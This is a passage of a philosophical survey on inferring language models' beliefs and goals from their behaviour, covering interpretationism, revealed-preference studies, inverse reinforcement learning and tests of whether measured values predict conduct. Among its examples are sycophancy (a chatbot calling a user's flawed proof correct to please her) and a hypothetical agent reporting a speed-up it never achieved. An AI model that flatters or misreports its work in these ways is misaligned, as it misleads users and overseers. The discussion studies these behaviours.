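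The reply also risks protecting any ascription from counterevidence. An interpreter who assumes there is a new agent whenever the behaviour surprises her can never discover that she was wrong. She can avoid this by deciding where one agent ends and another begins before she looks at the results, and then checking whether each agent pursues its supposed goal by different means when circumstances change. If a single conversation is too short for that, she can start several copies of it from the same point and obstruct each in a different way, or follow Lewis's later advice and treat all conversations with one network as members of a kind.

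Early experiments with games show how hard such results are to interpret. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a 2024 study in which an early version of ChatGPT tended to make more generous offers if it had previously played the responder, while a version based on GPT-4 did not change its offers. They take such adjustments as a sign that models can plan around other players. A model would behave this way if it had learned what it is like to receive a poor offer, but also if its goals drifted with whatever it had just read.

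### Agents that use tools

Systems that work through long tasks give an interpreter much more behaviour to explain. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) describe coding agents that divide a job into parts, edit several files, run tests and change their approach when something fails. Many write out a plan and then follow it. An interpretationist would naturally say that such an agent has beliefs about the code, wants to meet the user's specification and intends to carry out its plan.

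Goldstein and Levinstein see several complications. The user sets the agent's goal, so the desire we ascribe to it just repeats her instructions. Each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, so the agent never builds up a lasting set of beliefs. Its behaviour also depends on the text it learned to predict, later training, the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. These can conflict, and there is no clear order of priority among them. The philosopher Raphaël Millière argues that approval training and similar methods produce only shallow tendencies that depend heavily on the prompt. The agent's "desires" may then have no overall order.

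Some of these points are stronger than others. An agent can get its goals from instructions and still pursue them, as an employee can with goals set by her manager. But we already know from the instructions what the agent was supposed to want, so its behaviour is evidence only if it shows whether the agent has adopted that goal or a substitute. The lack of memory depends on the surrounding program, which can save notes and pass them to the next session. It also matters less if the session is the agent, because a belief need not outlast the agent that has it.

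The patchwork makes inference hardest. Suppose a developer's instructions tell an agent never to delete files, and a user asks it to free up disk space. If the agent deletes some old files in one run and refuses in another that differs only in wording, we can't rank the two goals. If it always refuses and looks for other ways to free up space, we can infer that it ranks the developer's instruction above the user's request.

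### One desire or many

Frankish's claim that a chatbot wants only to play the chat game would do away with the patchwork, because all its behaviour would serve one desire. He argues for it as follows:

1. We can predict a chatbot's replies in useful detail only by treating it as having beliefs and desires, so it has some.
2. We should ascribe to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs, and nothing richer than prediction requires.
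3. Needs belong to beings that sustain and reproduce themselves, and people want to communicate because they depend on one another. A language model is a static system with no needs.
4. We therefore have no grounds for saying that it wants to inform, advise or warn anyone.
5. Its replies must have some motive if they are to count as actions, and a desire to play the chat game is enough to predict them.

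The rules of the game come from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of cooperative conversation, which require a reply to be suitably informative, truthful or well supported, relevant and clear. Instructions can modify the rules for a session, for example by asking for fiction. The same desire can therefore produce very different behaviour in different conversations, so some apparent instability is not evidence of changing goals. Frankish also considers the suggestion that the model wants to predict the next word. To predict the Balzac answers from that desire, we would have to ascribe very detailed beliefs about word sequences to the model, which would be no easier than working from the system's design.

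Steps 2 and 5 don't fit together well. A chatbot has no more need to play a game than to inform anyone. Frankish accepts the desire to play because it is the least he can ascribe and still predict the replies. By that standard, we should also accept a desire to inform, or a desire for approval, if it predicts what the model does where the desire to play the chat game predicts the wrong behaviour or none.

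Lederman and Mahowald similarly hold that a hypothesis explains behaviour well if it is simple enough compared with its rivals and makes accurate enough predictions across a wide range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. Gravity explains an apple's fall better than a desire to reach the ground does, because the two explanations are about equally simple but gravity predicts more accurately what would happen in other circumstances. Cell biology might explain why someone buys a coffee, but that explanation would be far more complicated than saying she wants one and would predict little better.

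We can apply this standard to the chat game using an agent that has to make a program run faster. The agent times the program, rewrites a slow function, discovers that the new version gives wrong results for empty files, restores the old version and tries something else. Frankish could say that each command is what a cooperative partner would write at that point, and he does allow further desires that serve the desire to play. But to predict that the agent will restore the old function, we have to suppose that it wants the program to be fast and still give correct results. That desire is mostly about the program, not the conversation. Frankish ascribes richer desires to people because they do more than talk, and that reason therefore applies to agents like this one too.

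He could still be right that the desire to play comes first and the desire about the program is only a means to it. The two desires would call for different actions if the agent couldn't speed the program up but could write a convincing report that it had.

### Whether the words mean anything

An interpreter who takes a chatbot's output "the proof is correct" as a claim about a proof assumes that the chatbot's words have meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the words are meaningless, because meaning requires intentions and language models have no intentions.

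Their argument for the first premise starts with ambiguous sentences. Sita sees a sports bat in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone around her thinks she is talking about the sports bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that she said something false, and they conclude that her intention must determine what "bat" meant. They extend this to all words, because sounds and marks could belong to countless possible languages and a speaker has to connect them with the conventions of one. This takes beliefs about what words mean and intentions to use them accordingly, though a speaker may be unable to put either into words.

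They support the second premise by pointing out that a network receives numbers standing for tokens, which often don't match units of meaning. It gets the same numbers for "bat" whether the word means the animal or the club. Training rewards only predicting tokens, so any beliefs the network has would be about how tokens follow one another.

The point about "bat" holds only at the first step. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that the network starts with the same list of numbers for every occurrence of a word, but revises the list at each later stage based on the surrounding text. Training on tokens also doesn't limit a network to information about tokens. In an experiment they discuss, researchers trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A second program could classify each square on the board as black, white or empty from the model's internal states, with an error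 rate of 1.7%. This is evidence that the model represented the board. Such experiments don't settle whether any model also has intentions to communicate.

Lederman and Mahowald examine the library view, on which words a machine produces can have meaning without the machine intending anything. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare because of its causal link to what the author wrote. A language model's sentences could inherit their meaning similarly, because the model reliably passes on the intelligibility of the text it learned from.

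Lederman and Mahowald illustrate the problem that invented names pose for this view by asking GPT-4 to choose a historical figure and describe that person truthfully under a new name. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although presumably no human author had used it for him. Lederman and Mahowald ask whether the intentions needed for the name to refer could belong to the raters, the developers, the user or the reader. They find the reader the most promising candidate but doubt that this works, since a reader could also make sense of words traced in sand by the wind.

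Except perhaps in such cases, an interpreter can use the ordinary meanings of a model's words without first deciding whether it has intentions. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, she can't treat those words as assertions, so the manifestation principle doesn't apply. She could still follow Lewis's preferred order, which starts by treating speech like any other behaviour. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves accept that people can learn truths from a chatbot's output.

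### Thinking without reasons

The rationalisation principle applies only to a system that does things for reasons. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, argue that ChatGPT isn't one. They claim that thinkers are by nature rational, in the sense that they respond correctly to their evidence. If ChatGPT were a thinker, they argue, it would not respond correctly to its evidence, so it isn't a thinker.

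*How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) sets out Stoljar and Zhang's argument that ChatGPT is not a rational thinker. For Stoljar and Zhang, a thinker is rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if its premises entail or support its conclusion. They allow for the ordinary lapses that psychologists find in people. They object that ChatGPT's premises would all be about patterns of tokens. It would infer where a novelist married from the fact that "Berdychiv" tends to follow certain words. This objection is weak if "support" includes ordinary evidence, since what many writers say about a wedding is some evidence of where it took place. The Othello experiment also casts doubt on the claim that a model's premises could only be about tokens.

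Gottlieb and colleagues dispute the other premise, that thinkers are rational. Being irrational in the relevant sense means making incorrect inferences, and making an inference, even an incorrect one, is a form of thinking. For example, a lioness may have learned that she can safely attack giraffes when their legs are stuck in sand. If she attacks one when the sand is slightly too shallow and gets kicked, she has still made an inference.

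This is convincing where we already know what someone believes. But an interpreter has to infer a system's beliefs from its behaviour, and if nothing the system did ever made sense given the beliefs she ascribed, she would have no reason to ascribe those beliefs instead of others. Stoljar and Zhang's premise is more plausible as a limit on interpretation than as a claim about the nature of thought.

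Gottlieb and colleagues propose that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association. In association, one idea brings up another without being a reason for it, as "Paris" may bring up "France". Reasons have no effect on such links. Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, may feel sick at its smell even after learning that poison caused the vomiting. She can lose the aversion through extinction, where she repeatedly encounters the smell without getting sick, or counterconditioning, where the smell becomes linked with something pleasant.

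They compare this with the ways people change a model's behaviour. Further training on text works like extinction. A model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will stop following "sleep" with "furiously" once it has seen enough ordinary sentences. Approval training works like counterconditioning, because low scores attach a negative value to replies such as "that's a stupid question". Changing the temperature doesn't act on any particular link. Conversation is the difficult case, because models seem to respond to reasons there. If told that *y* is 3, 5 and 7 when *x* is 1, 2 and 3, a model will work out that *y* is 9 when *x* is 4.

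Gottlieb and colleagues admit that this doesn't look much like association, but they deny that the model is responding to a reason. They argue that an agent can act for a reason only if it believes that reason, and that a model's beliefs lie in its weights, the adjustable numbers in the network. The weights don't change during a conversation, so on their view a model can't come to believe what a user tells it.

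They hope that nothing depends on whether the thinker is the model or one of its instances, but this argument does. If the agent is the conversation, the accumulated text is part of its memory, and each message changes it. Goldstein and Levinstein draw a similar distinction between lasting beliefs, which would lie in the weights, and passing ones, which would lie in the network's activity as it processes a text and can change from one message to the next. The lutefisk example also suggests that the choice of agent matters. A chatbot that has called Baltimore the capital of Texas will usually stop once a user corrects it, at least until the conversation ends, whereas learning of the poison doesn't relieve the diner's nausea.

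Even if models sometimes reason, some of their replies may be purely associative. The chatbot might call the proof correct only because high scores in training strengthened that kind of reply, without believing anything about the proof or expecting approval. It would then be wrong to interpret the reply as an attempt to inform or to win approval, because the chatbot had no reason for giving it.

### When a non-rational explanation is better

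Some social scientists have developed pragmatic, pluralist approaches to interpreting apparently irrational behaviour in cultures other than their own. In *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, Browning and Theunissen (2026) recommend these approaches for interpreting models. They argue that the approaches help us judge when a model's behaviour really is irrational and when an explanation that doesn't mention reasons is better.

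A strange reply from a language model may be rational given the model's evidence. Someone who miscounts the letters in a word she can see has made a mistake about evidence in front of her, but a language model receives the word as one or two tokens. Its evidence may not include the letters, so a wrong count can be a reasonable guess. Lewis's charity principle makes this allowance for the circumstances of Karl, the person being interpreted.

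In other cases, we can explain the reply by how the system works, without referring to what it believes or wants. If a chatbot gives the wrong date for a battle once in fifty attempts, we can test whether the random choice of tokens is responsible by setting the temperature to zero. An error caused by random choice should mostly disappear, while one caused by a false belief should remain. By Lederman and Mahowald's standard, we should prefer the explanation by chance if it is simpler and predicts the errors at least as well.

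Before calling a model irrational, we need to rule out other explanations for its mistake. Suppose that within one conversation a model agrees that a step in a proof is invalid, agrees that the proof depends on that step, and still calls the proof correct. The model has used the relevant evidence, so ignorance doesn't explain the verdict, and if the pattern persists over many attempts, neither does chance. Bad reasoning could explain it. But if the model makes this mistake mainly when the user says that she wrote the proof, bad reasoning alone wouldn't explain why authorship matters, and we should look for a goal that the verdict serves or a habit left over from training.

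## Inferring goals from choices

An interpreter can learn little about what a model wants from one odd verdict on a proof, but she can give the model hundreds of choices and look for utilities that explain them all. The rationalisation principle requires each chosen option to have at least as much utility as its alternatives. This is hard to apply strictly to a language model. Suppose the model chooses outcome A over outcome B in 73 of 100 attempts. All 100 choices can satisfy the principle only if A and B have equal utility, but equal utility wouldn't explain why the model picks A so much more often.

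### A rule for noisy choices

Researchers usually assume that an agent tends to pick the better option but sometimes doesn't. In the most common version, the probability that it picks option *a* is proportional to exp(βU(*a*)):

P(*a*) = exp(βU(*a*)) / Σ exp(βU(*b*))

Here exp(*x*) is *e*, about 2.72, raised to the power *x*, and *b* runs over all the options. With two options, the odds of A against B are exp(β × (U(A) − U(B))). In the example the odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7, so β times the utility gap is about 1. If β is 1, the gap is about 1, and if β is 2, it is about 0.5.

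β stands for how reliably the agent's choices follow its utilities. At zero it picks at random, and as β grows it picks the best option more and more often. The choices reveal only the product of β and the gap, so an agent that cares a lot but chooses carelessly looks just like one that cares less and chooses carefully. Researchers often set β to 1, which is harmless as long as the true value stays the same throughout. But if a model handles long descriptions less reliably than short ones, they may wrongly conclude that it cares less about the outcomes with long descriptions.

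When a model answers with a single token, β depends partly on the temperature setting. Halving the temperature doubles β, so the model in the example would pick A 88% of the time instead of 73%. This increase would not be evidence of a stronger preference for A.

A model's choices can also contradict the rule. If a model picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, then under the rule it should pick A over C 88% of the time, whatever β is, because the two utility gaps add up. If it picks A over C only 60% of the time, no set of utilities fits all three results.

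Most decisions also depend on beliefs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, therefore ask a model for its probabilities as well as its decision, then find the weights on each kind of error that best explain the two together. Suppose a model puts the chance of an infection at 20% and recommends treatment. If it is acting on that probability and chooses the option with the lower expected harm, it must regard a missed infection as at least four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

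### Recovering a reward from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a developer chooses a reward function, which scores actions or outcomes, and trains a system to behave in ways that score well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and computes a reward function that would make it optimal or nearly so. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for this in 2000. Many reward functions fit any given behaviour, including one that gives zero for everything, so they favoured those under which the observed actions score much higher than the alternatives. Some later methods use the noisy choice rule instead of assuming perfect choices.

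Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried to recover the reward behind a language model's training in a case where they already knew the answer:

1. They trained a classifier to score text for toxicity, and made the reward higher for less toxic text.
2. They trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million adjustable numbers, to earn this reward.
3. They paired non-toxic outputs from the trained model with toxic outputs that the model had produced for the same prompts before this training.
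4. They fitted a new reward function that gave the non-toxic text in each pair the higher score. The fit penalised pairs in the wrong order more heavily.

The recovered reward distinguished toxic from non-toxic text with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one. On toxicity tests, new models trained on the recovered reward matched or outperformed models trained on the original reward.

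By the end of fitting, the recovered rewards were also more accurate than the classifier they were meant to reconstruct. This is a reason for caution, because an exact reconstruction would have copied the classifier's mistakes. The fit may have learned what toxicity is directly from the pairs, which set non-toxic text against toxic text. An auditor who didn't know the training goal couldn't have sorted the examples this way. In a smaller experiment with 500 short sentences, the recovered reward had a precision of 0.75, so a quarter of its positive classifications were wrong. Precision fell to 0.64 when the researchers left out the toxic examples.

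A single best-fitting reward also hides how many others fit nearly as well. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) instead compute a probability distribution over rewards. They start with a broad distribution, update it on successive batches of paired outputs, and check whether it narrows. They also add irrelevant keywords to prompts. The reward estimates should become less certain on these unfamiliar inputs. If they become more certain, the method has probably learned a shortcut. Finally, they train the original model on the average inferred reward, which in their tests reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward.

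The distribution covers only rewards that are weighted sums of features the researchers chose. More data will normally narrow it even if the true reward isn't among those rewards, so a narrow distribution doesn't show that the inferred reward is right. Both methods estimate the reward used in training, which may differ from the model's goals. A model trained to avoid toxic text might have the goal of being polite or of getting approval, or it might just have become less likely to swear.

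### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure models' preferences without assuming anything about their training. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which one each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the outcomes to cancel out any bias towards one letter.

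Their rule for noisy choices differs slightly from the one above. The utility of each outcome varies from one attempt to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. This allows a model to be more erratic about some outcomes than others. Mazeika and colleagues then measured how coherent the choices were, and compared models by their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

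| What they measured | Result for more capable models |
|---|---|
| How consistently a model picks the same outcome when the question is repeated or reordered | More consistent |
| How often it prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x* | Less often, under 1% for the largest models |
| How well the fitted utilities predict choices not used in the fit | Better |
| Whether it values a gamble at the gamble's expected utility | Closer match |
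| Whether it values a situation according to the outcomes it is likely to lead to | Closer match |
| How often it names its highest-utility option in answer to an open question | More often, over 60% for the largest models |

If the models had chosen at random between the outcomes in each pair, a quarter of all triples would have formed a cycle. The largest models' choices were therefore far from random.

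Some of the utilities were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues estimated how a model trades off lives in different countries by fitting a curve for each country, in which utility rises with the logarithm of the number of people saved. They concluded that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. On these curves, a tenfold exchange rate means the country affects the choice about as much as whether one person is saved or ten.

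A model can rank these outcomes coherently without wanting the ones it ranks highest. As a control in a later experiment, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, asked five models to rank entities alphabetically, which they did almost flawlessly. An alphabetical ranking contains no cycles, and fitted utilities would predict it very well, but it doesn't show that the models want the entities that come first.

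The utilities inferred from a model's choices can depend on which character it is playing. Mazeika and colleagues had one model answer as various American politicians. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump 0.13. When a model isn't told whom to answer as, its utilities are therefore probably best read as those of the chatbot character.

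### Wording, order and the option to decline

Some models answer "A" whichever outcome comes first. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models do this to express indifference when they have to pick an option, rather than because they have no real preferences and just favour a letter. GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but in both orders it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Averaging over the two orders also made the fitted utilities more accurate for a wide range of models.

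This shows that GPT-4o's choices respond to the amount of money, but it doesn't show that "A" means indifference. A bias towards the first letter would produce the same pattern, since it would determine the choice when preferences are weak but not when they are strong. Which explanation is right affects the utility estimates. Suppose a model's utility for the car exceeds its utility for $3,000 by 0.5, β is 1, and being labelled "A" adds 2 to an option's score. The model will pick the car 92% of the time when the car is labelled "A" and 18% of the time when it is labelled "B". The average is 55%, which implies a utility gap of only about 0.2 rather than 0.5.

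A third answer, such as "no preference", would help separate these explanations, because an indifferent model should use it. An option to decline would also give the scale a meaningful zero. Forced choices can show that a model prefers one task to another, but not whether it would rather do neither. *Do LLMs have stable preferences*, a blog post on models' choices between tasks, includes an opt-out and fixes its rating at 0, a method borrowed from Anthropic. A positive rating then means that the model usually chooses the task over opting out.

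Evidence is mixed on whether the wording of a prompt changes the values a model appears to have. Mazeika and colleagues repeated their questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options, and in the middle of long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it barely changed, but none of these variations altered the meaning of the question. Tang, Pan and colleagues tested prompting strategies that might influence a model's values, and argue in *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems* that value rankings are not stable.

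Changing the situation described in the prompt can have a large effect on a model's choices. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, a 2026 comparison of models' and people's purchases, the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested buying for pleasure rather than for practical use. People are also sensitive to such cues, so this doesn't count against models having preferences. But a utility for "the premium product" is incomplete unless it specifies the purpose of the purchase.

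Researchers can also get conflicting answers about a basic preference, such as dislike of inequality. Palmer (2026) reports Federal Reserve research in which most models favoured equal splits when dividing money, and estimates of their dislike of inequality were higher than in similar experiments with people. Hiding the social context moved the models towards maximising their own payoff. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, also from 2026, estimated that models put close to zero weight on inequality, both in standard questionnaires and in strategic games. The two studies used different models and tasks, which may explain the disagreement. The second study also found that models put more weight on a partner's payoff and on the environment in the questionnaires than in the games.

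### Being informative or agreeable

A researcher can also start with a few goals that a speaker might have and estimate how much each one matters to the speaker, rather than rank outcomes. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this with a model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people. The Kempner Institute article on kind and informative replies is based on this research.

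In a typical scenario, someone asks an expert baker how her cake tasted. The prompt gives the baker's true opinion, from one to five stars, and asks which of eight descriptions he would choose. The options are four adjectives and their negations, such as "not amazing". The psychological model supposes that he balances three utilities:

- Informational utility is higher the more likely the listener is to work out the true rating.
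- Social utility is higher the better the rating the listener will infer.
- Presentational utility is higher the more likely the listener is to think that the speaker has a certain balance of honesty and kindness. A number φ describes this balance, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information.

The probability of each description is proportional to exp(αU), where U is the weighted sum of the three utilities and α has the same role as β. Calling a one-star cake "terrible" would be informative but unkind, while calling it "amazing" would be kind but uninformative. People asked to be both informative and kind often choose something indirect, such as "not amazing". Murthy and colleagues asked each language model separately which descriptions were true of which ratings. They then searched for the values of the weights, φ and α that best explained that model's choices.

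Models that reasoned before answering showed a stronger inferred goal of appearing informative. Their φ was 0.23 higher with a low reasoning budget, and 0.21 higher with a medium one, than that of models that didn't reason. The Anthropic and OpenAI reasoning models also put more weight on informational utility, but Google's didn't differ significantly. The effect may not be due to reasoning alone, because Google and OpenAI were each represented by different models with and without reasoning. Comparing low and medium budgets for the same model avoids this problem, and φ didn't differ significantly between them.

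Instructions had a stronger effect on models than on people. When told to make someone feel good rather than give informative feedback, the models shifted towards a low φ, a high presentational weight, and low informational and social weights, a pattern that Murthy and colleagues associate with sycophancy. These values describe a speaker who tries to look kind more than to make the listener think well of the cake. The sharpest change came between no reasoning and a low reasoning budget, so reasoning seems to amplify the effect of some instructions.

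Murthy and colleagues also tracked two open models through further training on preference data, using two datasets and two training algorithms, for eight combinations in all. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. Data that emphasised harmlessness and helpfulness produced a higher social weight, and data that emphasised truthfulness and following instructions produced a higher informational weight. The starting model still mattered more than the data or the algorithm. Murthy and colleagues take this as evidence that the text a model first learns from has a lasting influence. But both starting models had already been trained as assistants, which could also explain the difference between them.

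The method can weigh only the goals the researchers included, and approval from a rater isn't one of them. It would assign a high informational weight to a model that expects raters to reward frank feedback, even if the model's only goal were approval.

### Do measured values predict conduct?

If a ranking reflects what a model wants, it should help us predict what the model does when nobody is asking about its preferences. Hua, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, using 43,960 existing questions that each made a model trade off two values. The questions covered 3,302 values, including "copyright respect" and "dramatic craft", and an automatic grader had scored how strongly each reply expressed each value. The researchers treated every question as a contest between two values and estimated each value's strength with the Bradley–Terry model,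 the two-option form of the noisy choice rule, allowing for questions whose wording favoured one side.

The strengths correctly predicted the winner in contests left out of the fit 88.1% of the time for xAI's Grok-4, 85.6% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 62.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A single ranking therefore describes some models much better than others.

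Hua and colleagues then had an AI auditor hold longer conversations with four of the more predictable models, covering 20 pairs of values. The rankings predicted better than chance which value would prevail, and were most accurate when the two values differed greatly in strength. They were less useful for predicting refusals. The researchers reworded borderline requests to include values that a model ranked highly, but overall this didn't make the models more likely to comply. They suggest that training has given models something like fixed rules about refusing. The rewording was also a weak test. In one case, because Grok-4 ranks academic excellence highly, the researchers had a user who asked for reasons why women drive badly add that he expected to ace his calculus exam. Complying wouldn't have furthered academic excellence, so the addition gave even a model that ranks it highly no new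 reason to comply.

Slama and colleagues used more concrete preferences. They asked five leading models to choose between 72 entities in pairs, and separately to rank 36 of them. The two methods agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. In new conversations, they tested whether these preferences predicted other behaviour:

| Behaviour | Relation to the measured preferences |
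|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities to donate to | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 between entities | Correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less preferred entities, correlations of 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answering reading questions to win money for an entity | Two models slightly more accurate for preferred entities, one less accurate, two with no clear difference |
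| Research and hacking tasks to win money for an entity | No significant difference for any model |

The high correlations for advice are weaker evidence of the model's goals because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are very similar questions. A model could answer both from the same opinion about which causes are good. The reading questions test more directly whether the model wants an entity to benefit, since a better performance would bring the entity more money. Performance differed by less than one percentage point between the most and least preferred entities, even in the models that showed the expected effect. The tests on longer tasks covered only ten entities, so they could have missed a small effect.

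In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) looked for the same link in writing. They fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit. They then asked each model to write a piece for a competition, which could be an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation. In the prompt, they promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, such as saving people of a given nationality, if the piece won. Other models judged pairs of pieces without seeing the promises.

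| Comparison | How often the first piece won, ignoring ties |
|---|---|
| Promise of a highly ranked outcome or a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make a strong effort or no appeal | 76.8% |
| Told "you are world-class" or "you are skilled" | 61.2% |
| Promise of a harmful outcome or no promised outcome | 40.5% |

The appeal shows that the models could write better and that the judges could detect the improvement. But promising an outcome the model ranked highly made no reliable difference, even when that outcome was saving 1,000 lives. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the utilities don't describe desires that motivate the models in this kind of work.

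On the action-based theory of desire, this conclusion depends on what the models believed. A model could want the outcome very much and still make no extra effort if it hardly believed the sponsor's promise. In a discussion of the experiment, *Do LLMs have desires*, a reader doubted whether such promises could be realistic in an essay-writing task. The reply was that more realistic tasks risk giving away what the researchers hope to see. The harmful promises lowered quality, which is some evidence that the models didn't dismiss the sponsor. But the models may have learned to respond badly to harmful wording whether or not they believed it.

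A model has less need to trust a promise when it can bring about the outcome itself. In *Value Leakage*, a 2026 study of how models' values affect their work, researchers told models to send a small amount of Bitcoin to various recipients and counted their attempts. All the models tried harder for some recipients than for others. The models also rated how much they liked each donation, from 0 to 100. These ratings correlated with the number of attempts at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Stated preferences did predict effort in this task, though far from perfectly. These models were newer than most of those in the writing experiment, so either the models or the task could explain why the results differ.

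## Inferring beliefs from statements and decisions

Whether a sponsor's promise should have motivated the models depends on whether they believed it, and we can't infer that from their choices between outcomes. We have three kinds of evidence about what a model believes: what it asserts, the probabilities it states or assigns to answers, and what it does when something depends on the answer. To use any of them, we have to assume something about what the model wants.

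An assertion is a sign of belief if the model wants to say what is true. A stated probability, such as a 70% chance that a proof is correct, is more informative, but interpreting it requires the same assumption, and the model must also be able to express its confidence as a number. Researchers can avoid this second requirement by measuring the probabilities the network assigns to "correct" and "incorrect" as its next word. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) proposes an account of credence based entirely on next-token probabilities. But these probabilities measure how likely the model is to write a word, so if training has taught it to please whoever wrote the proof, "correct" may be very probable whether or not the model believes the proof is correct.

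A decision can reveal a model's belief even if the model doesn't care about being honest. If an agent relies on a theorem to write a program that has to work, it probably believes the theorem, whatever it has said about it. To infer this, we need to know what the agent wants from the program and how much it minds each way the program could fail.

### One belief, many answers

After asking ChatGPT where Balzac married, Frankish asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was, and whether Berdychiv had any emotional significance for him. He then asked where Sally should go if Balzac is her favourite author and she wants to visit the town where her favourite author married. ChatGPT replied that Balzac wasn't in Rome, that the bride was in Berdychiv too, that the town mattered to him because he married there, and that Sally should visit Berdychiv. Anyone who ascribed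 to the model the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv, along with some ordinary beliefs about weddings, could have predicted the gist of every answer, though not the exact wording.

A model that had only memorised one sentence about the wedding would probably have done worse. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) formalises a similar idea by estimating the probability that a model has a structured belief, given that it answers a question and related questions correctly. Suppose a model with such a belief answers each related question correctly 95% of the time, and a model that has memorised a sentence does so 50% of the time. If the answers are independent, five correct ones favour the structured belief by (0.95 ÷ 0.5)⁵, or about 25 to 1.

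Frankish's questions weren't independent because the model could read its earlier answers. Once it had written "Berdychiv", it could keep later answers consistent with that text. Asking each question in a new conversation would be a stricter test.

Consistent answers can also hide a change of belief. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a game in which a model secretly picks something and answers yes-or-no questions about it. A model that has picked a horse could answer yes when asked whether the animal is a mammal and whether it lives on farms, then switch to a cow without contradicting itself.

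The Balzac dialogue is better evidence of what the model believes than of what it wants, because a model that wanted only the approval of careful raters would give the same answers.

Frankish considers whether the model might believe only that "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" is a good sentence to use when someone asks for the truth, rather than believing that Balzac was married there. He suspects that ascribing either belief would predict the same replies, in which case an interpretationist would treat the two ascriptions as descriptions of one pattern. Dennett had described a similar state in himself. He remembered the sentence from Chekhov's *Three Sisters* and would have bet on it in a quiz show, but he thought this state was very unlike his ordinary perceptual beliefs. Attitudes of this kind mainly guide what someone says, whereas an agent that had to book Sally's trip would need to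 act on the information.

### When a model acts against its answer

Suppose an agent tells Sally that Balzac married in Berdychiv, then books her a hotel in Paris. We can't tell from the booking alone whether the agent never believed this and was only repeating a sentence, believed it but failed to use the belief while booking, or wanted something else, such as a cheaper trip.

Khurram Yamin of Carnegie Mellon University has led several experiments on such mismatches. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave six small models 200 cases drawn from 20 datasets. In one case, a student has failed all nine courses taken so far, and the model must decide whether to offer academic support. The penalty is 100 for offering unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to help a student who then drops out. If the model believes the student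 will drop out with probability *p*, the expected penalty is 100 × (1 − *p*) for offering support and 1,000 × *p* for doing nothing. Offering support has the lower expected penalty when *p* is above 100 ÷ 1,100, or about 0.091, so a model that puts the chance of dropping out at 0.3 should offer it.

When the models gave only a probability and a decision, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability stated in the same response. The larger models did little better than the smaller ones. When prompted to work through the payoffs first, three of the six models made this mistake only 5–8% of the time. This suggests that those three had trouble with the calculation, since a hidden preference for doing nothing would probably have continued to affect their decisions. Training on the correct procedure also helped, though less for kinds of payoff that the training had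 left out.

The stated probabilities also changed when the prompt included the costs, although the evidence about each case stayed the same. With direct questions, the shift exceeded what random variation would explain by 0.16 to 0.24. The probability these models state before a decision may therefore be a poor guide to the one they state while deciding.

### Coherent credences

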